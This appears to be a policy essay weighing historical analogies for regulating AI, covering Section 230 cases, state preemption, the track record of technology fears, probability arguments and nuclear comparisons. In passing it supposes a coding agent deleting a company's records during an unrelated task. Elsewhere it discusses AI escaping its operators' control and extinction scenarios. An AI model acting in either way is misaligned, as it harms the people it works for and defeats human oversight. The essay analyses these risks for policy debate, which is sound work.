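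In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that when TikTok's algorithm showed a child a "Blackout Challenge" video, the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Other courts disagree. In 2025, a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms remain protected editorial functions, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

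### Is a chatbot a search engine or an author?

Section 230 might protect a chatbot's maker if the chatbot, like a search engine, mostly points to pages that other people wrote. But if the chatbot writes its own statements, its maker is probably an "information content provider", which the law defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

*Does Section 230 Protect AI*, by Brown, reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a Republican congressman, thinks it doesn't cover what a chatbot writes. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take the same view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The lawyer Collin Walke was less sure. He told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend the protection as far as they could, and that some courts had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral".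 Senator Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to rule out immunity for generative AI, but Senator Cruz objected and blocked it.

A chatbot is like a search engine in some ways. It learned from other people's writing, the user chooses the question, and many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources. When a chatbot quotes a page word for word, it closely resembles a search engine. But Section 230 made sense because somebody else had made the statement and the victim could sue that person, and there is no such person if the chatbot made up the accusation.

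A Munich court dealt with this problem under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the software had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court classified the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. In an American case, the company Wolf River alleges that an AI Overview invented claims about it and cited sources that didn't contain them, according to the Daily Journal.

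American courts have so far decided most cases about AI output without settling what Section 230 covers.

| Case | What the AI did | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated users' posts | X kept its protection | Section 230 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | Held allegedly harmful conversations with a minor | The case went ahead | Duty of care |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | Made false statements about a man | OpenAI won | Ordinary defamation law |
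| *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) | Helped to write scam advertisements | The case went ahead | Meta's tool may have created some content, so Section 230 might not apply |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (2026) | Allegedly accused an activist of sexual crimes | The case went ahead | Ordinary defamation law |

Chatbot makers have sometimes avoided the question. In the *Garcia* case, Character.AI raised several defences but did not claim Section 230. One expert told Fortune that this was a kind of admission that the claim probably wouldn't work.

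*Bouck* is the most revealing case because people and software both contributed to the advertisements. Scammers made them with Meta's tools, which the plaintiffs say added text and images the scammers never requested. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call it unprecedented that the court accepted such material could be "the creation of Meta". A comparison with either a search engine or an author is too simple here, because the scammers and Meta can both be responsible for the same advertisement.

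Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) uses another comparison, in which an online service is a pipe that carries other people's water. The owner isn't responsible for the water's quality, but that may change if the owner filters the water or adds some. In August 2026, the law firm said courts had yet to decide how to treat AI features that filter or add content. It advised companies to label AI output and keep it separate from users' posts.

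Losing Section 230's protection doesn't make a company liable for every mistake. In *Walters*, the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because ChatGPT carried warnings that its answers could be wrong and the company had worked hard to reduce errors. Robby Starbuck has got further against Google, whose earlier chatbot, Bard, allegedly also offered arguments for his execution. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams wrote that the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but she relied on ordinary precedents in refusing to dismiss it. Easterbrook would probably support applying existing law in this way.

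### Users' harms and second chances

Light rules were a reasonable risk for the early internet for two reasons. Harms came mainly from users, so even when a law protected the service, the user who caused the harm could still be held responsible. Governments could also change the rules later, because most of the damage built up slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

The first feature was never perfect, since many wrongdoers were anonymous or had no money, and it weakened when platforms began choosing what each user saw. AI weakens it further. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a convincing phishing email, the harm still comes partly from a user. But if a chatbot falsely states that someone committed a crime, or a coding agent deletes a company's records while doing an unrelated task, no user intended the result. Section 230 may not apply to the deleted records, because the complaint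 would be about what the agent did rather than what it published.

The second feature held, but correction took a long time. Congress waited 22 years to make its first major cut in Section 230, and courts have done much of the other narrowing. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that even small services will now have to fight long, costly cases. Masnick complains in Techdirt that judges had already "chipped away" at the law for several years. Both dislike the trend, but their complaints are good evidence that the rules could change while Congress was stuck.

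Many of AI's harms allow the same kind of correction. Courts can adjust defamation law case by case, and Congress dealt with sexual deepfakes while the technology was still fairly new. But a 22-year delay would be much more dangerous with a technology that improves as fast as AI. A new law might come too late after a large attack or a loss of control, so for those risks AI lacks the chance for later correction that was critical in the case Cruz wants to repeat.

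### Should Congress override state AI laws?

The 1990s precedent now matters most in a dispute over whether Congress should stop states from making their own AI rules. At a hearing in May 2025, Cruz said that choosing a light touch had "benefited America massively", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) agreed, saying AI could help consumers and workers "just as the internet spurred tremendous growth". Cruz promised an "intentionally and decisively light touch" approach that would prevent "needless state over-regulation", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

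Some Republicans drew the other lesson. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defended states for "standing up for their citizens" and argued that Congress shouldn't block their laws until it had passed its own protections for children online. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment, which removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, welcomed the plan and warned that "an overly restrictive approach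 not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

Later proposals moved away from the 1990s model by adding federal duties. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws. But that draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, a power with no counterpart in Clinton's framework.

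CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, so 94 percent of the benefit depends on assuming that state laws slow adoption. They might, since state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and 131 became law. But Lawfare argues that some constraints could speed adoption by making people trust AI more, and Clinton's officials thought clearer law would help online trade in the same way.

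The Internet Tax Freedom Act, cited in Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, is a closer precedent than Clinton's general policy. This 1998 law stopped states from taxing internet access, at first for three years and later permanently. It shows that Congress can hold states back while an industry grows, but it only barred certain taxes. States could still prosecute an online shop for fraud. Clinton's officials worried about inconsistent state laws, but for contracts they wanted every state to adopt the same model code voluntarily.

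Two other cases are closer still, because they concerned harm to consumers. In 2003 Congress passed a national law on junk email that overrode a much stricter California law two weeks before that law was due to take effect. Spam kept growing for years, and email filters did more than the federal law to make it bearable. That same year, California began requiring companies to tell customers when hackers stole their data. Congress left that law alone, and every other state eventually passed a version of it. Companies now have to comply with some fifty slightly different laws, but customers in every state learn when hackers steal their data.

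The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, at first resembled the spam law. It would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In November Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. A state could then go first, as California did with data breaches, but companies would still face the patchwork of rules that Schruers's group wants Congress to remove.

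## The general lesson that fears were exaggerated and early rules failed

Some writers argue from many earlier technologies at once. They say either that people feared every new technology and it turned out well, or that governments rushed to regulate new technologies and did it badly. Both arguments are inductions from a run of past cases to the next one. They seem stronger than a single comparison because a critic who shows how AI differs from electricity still has to answer the comparisons with the telegraph, the car and the elevator. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces much of the disagreement about AI's future to beliefs about how history and technology develop, rather than to technical questions. The beliefs that past fears were exaggerated and that early rules failed are probably among the most common of these.

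### Monks, scribes and Luddites

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) makes the hopeful argument in a headline for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank: "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse."

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the case at more length. ITIF counts about half a dozen modern general-purpose technologies, including electricity, fossil fuels, motorised transport and computing. They brought problems such as pollution, traffic and climate change, but ITIF judges the balance "overwhelmingly positive". It expects the same of AI because AI also developed gradually. The mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and ITIF credits recent progress mainly to more data and cheaper computing power. ITIF concludes that people can manage AI's risks as they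 managed those of earlier technologies, "through evolving rules, practices, and system refinements".

ITIF concedes that the record would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike anything before it. Its argument therefore depends heavily on AI having developed gradually. That is weak support, because a technology based on old ideas can still have sudden effects. Hero of Alexandria, for example, described a toy steam turbine about 1,700 years before steam drove a factory.

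ITIF's history also supports ordinary regulation, since it lists rules among the things that make technologies manageable. A count of fears that came to nothing can therefore include correct warnings that people acted on. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. They were right, but the worst of the predicted harm never came because governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. The layer is now recovering.

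Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* opens with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who wrote a polemic against printing to the Doge of Venice in the early 1470s. He complained that cheap copies of Ovid were teaching girls to sin, and that printers were ruining scribes like him. The Doge ignored him. The essay then turns to similar complaints about writing, newspapers and the radio, and to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence.

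Transformer uses such stories to argue that opponents rarely stop a technology, though people often cite them to show that the fears were wrong. De Strata had good reason to worry about scribes, and the Luddites about their own prospects. For roughly three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose in Britain while wages and living standards did not, a period that some historians call Engels' Pause. A skilled worker who lost his trade in 1812 might not have lived to see conditions improve. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* also mentions the Luddites, as an early example of the exaggerated fear that machines will destroy jobs. The fear looks exaggerated over a century, since new work did appear, but work that appears decades later doesn't help somebody who needs a job next year.

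Whether a fear came true can also depend on who is judging. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* places warnings about AI in a tradition that includes a sixteenth-century Vicar of Croydon, who told his flock to root out printing before printing rooted them out. The vicar was Catholic, and printed books helped make England Protestant within a few decades. His fear came true, though most people today are glad that printing survived.

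Lists of failed predictions have a selection problem too. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) starts with Henry David Thoreau, who doubted whether Maine and Texas had anything important to tell each other by telegraph. People still quote him because he was so memorably wrong. Hardly anyone quotes Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, 101 years before Britain banned the last kind of asbestos. The article recommends debating the merits of each new idea instead of appealing to history.

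### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. To estimate the chance that a 60-year-old man will die within a year, an insurer could use the death rate among all men of 60, all smokers or all marathon runners. A man of 60 who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups, and the death rates of those groups differ. AI also belongs to many reference classes.

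| Reference class | Examples | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, motor transport, computing | Large benefits, with harms that people mostly managed |
| Labour-saving machines | Power looms, mechanical harvesters | Higher living standards in the end, after long losses for some workers |
| Hazards that experts warned about early | Asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs | Serious harm, often for decades before anyone acted |
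| Meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one | Humans and large flightless birds | Frequent extinction of the less capable species |

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* by citing past extinctions as a precedent. He points out that since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. He accepts that this differs from AI in many ways, but says the same is true of any precedent for a new event.

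Tokson splits extinction by AI into three steps that do have precedents, and multiplies their probabilities. The steps are that people build AI more capable than themselves, its aims conflict with theirs, and it wipes them out. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Someone who puts them at 50, 20 and 10 percent gets 1 percent, while someone who puts them at 90, 50 and 50 percent gets 22.5 percent. Either set of figures might seem reasonable to the person who chose it, so the method makes the disagreement easier to locate but doesn't settle it.

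The best way to choose a reference class is to look at what caused the outcome in its members, as in Bartha's test for a single analogy. General-purpose technologies turned out well partly because people stayed in charge of them and could correct mistakes. Species died out because humans hunted them or took their habitat, and the species could not stop them. Whether AI belongs with the technologies or with the humans depends on how far people will be able to control it, which we can't learn from either class.

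Past cases are also a poor guide once conditions change. *Don't Worry* gives the example of nuclear chain reactions, which fizzle out in ordinary natural uranium. Anyone relying on that evidence would have concluded that a large release of energy was impossible, but physicists made it possible by adding moderators, which slow neutrons down, and by making plutonium. The essay compares this with the claim that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. That claim is justified only if there is reason to think nobody can remove the unreliability.

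### Is alarm evidence of anything?

The claim that people always panic about new technology sounds like a reason to worry less about AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how much less to worry.

Suppose that one new technology in ten does serious harm. Before hearing any warnings, the odds that a given technology is harmful are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

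P(alarm, if the technology is harmful) / P(alarm, if the technology is harmless)

If 90 percent of harmful technologies cause alarm and 90 percent of harmless ones do too, the ratio is 1. The odds remain 1 to 9, and the probability of harm is still 10 percent. If people panic about everything, we should ignore the panic and keep our earlier estimate of the risk, not lower it. Alarm would be reassuring only if harmless technologies caused it more often than harmful ones.

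| Harmful technologies that cause alarm | Harmless technologies that cause alarm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm, given alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters who raises an alarm. De Strata competed with the printers and had no special knowledge of what their books would do. Warnings from people who build a technology, or who have spent their careers studying it, should be rarer when the technology is harmless. Tokson relies on such warnings, writing that a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. That may overstate the share, which ranged from 38 to 51 percent in the largest survey of the time, depending on how the question was worded. Even 38 percent is an unusual level of concern among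 people who make a product.

The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, thinks some calls for regulation come from chief executives who would make more money if the rules kept out new competitors. If he is right, these executives would warn about AI even if it were harmless, so their warnings should count for little. His explanation fits less well when the warnings come from academics with no AI company to protect.

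### Twenty harmless technologies

A defender of the hopeful argument can drop the point about panic and rely on outcomes alone. Suppose that 20 major technologies have arrived without causing a catastrophe on the scale that people fear from AI. (Electricity and cars have killed a great many people, so "harmless" has to mean the absence of such a catastrophe.) A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an event that has happened *k* times in *n* trials a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening next time. With no catastrophes in 20 cases, the probability that the next technology causes one is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

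The rule starts by treating every possible rate of catastrophe *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. At a given rate, the chance of *n* harmless cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weighting each rate by that chance and taking the average gives

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For ITIF's half-dozen technologies the answer is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. It would take 998 harmless technologies to bring it down to one in a thousand.

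Twenty harmless technologies are too few to rule out rare catastrophes. If one technology in ten caused a catastrophe, a run of 20 harmless ones would still occur about 12 percent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12.

The 4.5 percent figure is not a sound estimate of the risk from AI, because Laplace's rule starts from a probability of one half when there are no cases, which is unreasonable for the end of the world. Starting at 1 percent is equivalent to using the rule after 98 harmless cases, and twenty more lower the estimate to 1/120, or 0.83 percent. The lesson about evidence is the same, because the whole history of printing, steam, electricity and computing has lowered the estimate by less than a fifth. Most of the disagreement about AI must therefore come from people's starting estimates or from evidence about AI itself.

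The general lesson also depends on AI being the same kind of case as earlier technologies. If AI's agency or its contribution to its own development makes it different in kind, the earlier cases are even weaker evidence about its risks.

### Nobody left to cite the exception

The record also cannot include a technology that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to add it. People who look back will always find that no technology has wiped them out, however dangerous technology is.

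If 1,000 worlds each invented 20 technologies, and each invention had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, about 122 worlds would survive. Historians in all of them could report that no technology had ever killed everyone. Historians in another 1,000 worlds, where technology never kills everyone, would report the same thing. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of blind spot an "anthropic shadow".

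Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the hopeful argument. On one view, survivors were bound to see a clean record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record provides no information about extinction. On the other, survivors should also take into account that they exist. Of the 1,122 surviving worlds in the example, 1,000 are safe, so a historian who could equally well be in any of them should be 89 percent confident of living in a safe world. An ordinary calculation that ignores survivorship gives the same answer.

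The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If new technologies regularly killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it. The clean record is therefore decent evidence about disasters of that size, though it covers only 20 cases. It is weaker evidence about extinction, which is what the most worried people fear.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Researchers have tried to count how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which authorities failed to act on early warnings. Its editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but found none suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms.

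A case counted as a false alarm only if authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, as with acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. In another third the evidence remained uncertain. Most of the others were alarms on which no authority had acted, or cases where a measure against one risk had created another.

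The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and the programme caused some deaths. In the asbestos case, decision-makers made the opposite mistake of doing too little about a real danger, and the harm has been far greater.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the count includes highly uncertain risks as real, for example by taking statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proof of cause. If he is right, the criteria could have hidden some false alarms. The definition could also have hidden some, since it excludes any case where the evidence is unclear. Without the uncertain third of cases, there are four false alarms and about 29 real risks, which makes 12 percent false alarms. Verdicts can also change over time. Hansen and Tickner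 listed the link between mobile phones and brain cancer as uncertain, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

The count also covers less than what is at issue in debates about AI. It deliberately excludes fears that nobody acted on, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, so it can't be used to estimate how often people worry about nothing. But it does weaken the common claim that regulators often overreact, because the 88 cases came largely from critics looking for examples of overreaction, and most of their examples didn't hold up.

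### Wonder, fear, legislation

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a thorough case that early rules fail. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. His examples include press licensing, novels, comic books, radio, elevators and ChatGPT. He argues that the resulting rules tend to protect established companies and discourage experiments.

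Dickinson gives three reasons to expect this pattern to continue. Lawmakers can't gather the scattered and changing knowledge they would need to write good rules for a technology that is still developing. Large companies have more at stake in the details than ordinary voters do, so they shape the rules. And once an agency has issued a rule, changing it takes so long that the rule goes out of date, which lawyers call ossification. He would rather leave most of the work to courts applying general law on fraud, negligence and contracts.

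Some of the history cited against early rules is weaker evidence than it sounds. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) says that a "mountain of case law and regulations" developed to calm public fears of the elevator. Elevators still spread through every large city, and few people now worry that the cable will break, so it is hard to see what harm the rules did.

Their example of a California furniture safety rule is much stronger. From 1975 the state required the foam in furniture to resist a small flame, and manufacturers met the standard by adding chemicals. Because California was a large market, the rule in effect became a national one. Scientists later found that some of the chemicals could be toxic, but California didn't replace the flame test until 2013. Dickinson and Frazier call laws that persist like this "sticky", and conclude that policymakers are far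 more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They don't count cases to support that comparison, and Hansen and Tickner's list, though flawed, suggests the opposite for health and the environment.

### Red flags and steamboats

The favourite example of a foolish early rule is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, or Red Flag Act. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, compares it with SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Act applied to every self-propelled vehicle on a public road. It required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and drivers who broke the rules could be fined up to £10.

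Parliament had steam traction engines in mind, which could weigh 14 tons and had already been in fatal accidents. Horse-carriage operators and railways also lobbied for the law, as Dickinson would expect. By the 1890s the same rules covered petrol cars weighing about a ton. Parliament dropped the national requirement for the flag in 1878, but someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle. In 1896 it ended that requirement for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

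Critics often add that the law made Britain lose its lead in making cars. Lindsey repeats the claim but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond his scope. The claim is doubtful, at least if it means a lasting loss. Karl Benz didn't build his petrol car in Germany until 1885, so for its first twenty years the law held back steam vehicles. It then delayed petrol cars in Britain by about a decade. By the 1930s Britain was producing more cars than any other country in Europe.

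SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophe, take precautions and be able to shut the models down. Like the Red Flag Act, the bill based its rules on features of the machines of its day. Over time, the Red Flag Act applied to more vehicles that it was never meant for, whereas SB 1047 would probably have missed more of the models it was meant for, because training costs were falling and no agency could lower the $100 million threshold. Lindsey notes that Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7, one of the leading models of early 2025, for a few tens of millions of dollars and with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

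The two laws also differed in what they restricted. The Red Flag Act did so much damage because it took away the main advantage of motor vehicles, their speed. SB 1047 would have put no general limit on what a model could do, though it would have barred developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If the British law failed mainly because it took away the technology's main advantage, SB 1047 did not have the same flaw.

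Lindsey's other cases are less well known and count against waiting. Steamboats had been running commercially on American rivers for 31 years when all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. Congress passed a safety law that summer. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable" without defining either word, and it let local judges appoint the inspectors. In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had two lifeboats for some 500 passengers and had apparently passed its inspection. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, which had a badly patched boiler, blew up, and more than 1,700 people died. Congress did not create a national inspection service until 1871.

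The steamboat laws failed because they were vague and badly enforced, not because they were too strict. Their failure is a reason to write clearer rules, pay competent people to enforce them, and revise them before the next disaster. The claim that early rules fail combines two different histories, and only one supports waiting. Lindsey himself concludes that AI needs detailed rules, expert regulators, and regular review.

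### The recombinant DNA rules

The rules on recombinant DNA are the best counterexample to the claim that early regulation fails. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg held off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

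In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks. For many experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment.

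All this happened before anybody fell ill, and mostly before the technique had any commercial use. Scientists tested the danger directly, for example by putting a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, and found it much smaller than they had feared. The institutes began to relax the guidelines in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years, whereas on Dickinson's account the rules should have hardened and held the field back. Genentech, a new company, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982.

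James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and some other scientists later thought the precautions were excessive. They may have been right, and laboratories did lose time and money. But the loss was small, and the people responsible for the precautions relaxed them within a few years.

This success had causes that may not apply to AI. The guidelines were conditions on research grants, so the institutes could change them without Congress, which considered several bills on the subject but passed none. Nearly all the researchers depended on public money, and the most dangerous experiments were easy to describe in advance. Private companies carry out most advanced AI research with their own funds, and nobody has a test for loss of control as clear as feeding bacteria to mice. The case shows that early rules needn't be hard to change, especially if the people who write them plan to loosen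 them as evidence comes in, but it doesn't show that early rules for AI would go well.

### Can a mistake be undone?

Whether to act early or wait depends mainly on which mistake people could undo. Waiting is reversible if society can still correct the problem later without unbearable harm. Critics of early regulation usually assume that it can, and in most of their cases they are right. If Parliament had waited ten years to regulate traction engines, more people would have died on the roads, but Parliament could still have acted. The American government could also tighten its light internet rules after the 1990s, although it did so slowly.

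Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts can be slow, but argue that slowness is a virtue "when the alternative is locking in mistakes". But waiting can also lock in mistakes. Skladany points out in *Adaptive AI Laws* that a legislature that waits too long may face a new set of billionaires ready to capture the regulators. Dickinson also worries about powerful companies, but here that worry is a reason not to delay. Lawsuits also need a surviving plaintiff and a defendant who can pay, so they suit a false accusation by a chatbot much better than an attack that kills a million people.

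The time available to respond to a new technology can be very short. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that the first sign of nuclear fission came in December 1938, and that by April 1939 the German government was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses. AI's capabilities are also improving quickly compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

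Tokson recommends handling uncertain risks of catastrophe with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating is a slower industry and the worst result of waiting is extinction, maximin favours regulating. But maximin ignores how likely the outcomes are, so a far-fetched disaster could justify almost any restriction. It also gives no clear answer if regulation could itself lead to catastrophe, for example by delaying a defence against the next pandemic. Tokson limits it to risks that are more than trivial, so his argument still needs a rough estimate of probability.

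A rough estimate may be enough. Suppose a rule would cost the economy $10 billion and the disaster it guards against would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, the rule has to remove more than a tenth of it. A good rule should easily do that, but the steamboat law of 1838 might not have reduced the risk it addressed by that much. The calculation also leaves out any unexpected harm the rule does, such as the harm done by the furniture rule.

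Both sides say they want to keep options open. Dickinson and Frazier end their essay by urging lawmakers to "keep the future open", meaning to leave room for inventions. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) introduces an essay on "radical optionality" by claiming that the case for preserving options is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks AI could transform the world. A catastrophe could permanently eliminate nearly all possibilities, whereas a bad statute closes off some of them for years.

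Dickinson and Frazier's advice leaves more room for early action than their slogan does. They would allow temporary laws on specific gaps where "truly novel, systemic risks emerge". Each law would take effect only once an agency had the staff to enforce it, include a review of whether it had worked, and expire unless legislators renewed it. The recombinant DNA guidelines had no expiry date, but they were revised in much the same spirit. Waiting to learn more makes sense where people can correct mistakes later, but for systems that could help with a mass attack or escape their operators' control, an unnecessary temporary rule would be easier to undo than the harm from acting too late.

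## Nuclear weapons, aircraft and medicines as rival comparisons

People who want strict control of AI also draw on history, as Senator Hickenlooper did in November 2026 when he cited nuclear weapons and aircraft. The headline of Gioino's article presents his remarks as a call to regulate the leading models like both, but Hickenlooper made the weaker claim that rules for dangerous technologies are normal. He also thought it was good that the laboratories were moving as fast as they could.

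One of the so-called godfathers of AI argued in the Financial Times that AI "should be approached like other critical technologies", including medicine, aviation and nuclear energy (quoted in Rao, 2026, *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*).

Governments try to keep nuclear weapons away from almost everyone. They let millions of people use aircraft and medicines, but only after the manufacturer has produced evidence of safety. An argument that supports one kind of control may not support the other.

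### Uranium, chips and copies

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often justify the comparison by citing the scale of the possible harm and the rivalry between states.

By 1940 physicists could calculate that a nuclear bomb was feasible, and Hiroshima showed what one would do. Experts still disagree about whether AI could kill on that scale, so this feature belongs to the neutral analogy, the set of features not yet known to be shared. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can't settle that disagreement. The comparison is more useful once other evidence has made the danger credible and governments are deciding how to respond.

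The nuclear comparison fits AI better when it comes to rivalry between states, and the history of that rivalry is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed their most dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better. One explanation in Hatz's review is that by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no such shared understanding about AI. The review also describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

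Control of nuclear weapons has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention attributes this partly to how hard it is to make the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Even so, enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

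The same essay describes a contrasting case. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The government investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act for releasing such software, and protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. AI shares important features with both cases.

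| Feature | Enriched uranium | Encryption software | Leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of making it | High, since it takes an enrichment plant | Low, since one programmer can write it | High, since training takes thousands of advanced chips |
| Ease of detection | Fairly high, since it is radioactive | Very low | Mixed, since data centres are large but chips aren't radioactive |
| Ease of copying | None | Very high | Very high for anyone who has the model's weights |
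| Peaceful uses | Few, mainly electricity | Security for almost everything online | Uses in most of the economy |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that largely determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them can post the file online and run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow, whereas a thief who steals enough uranium for one bomb can make only one. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes the same contrast between fission, which requires rare materials, and models that spread cheaply after release.

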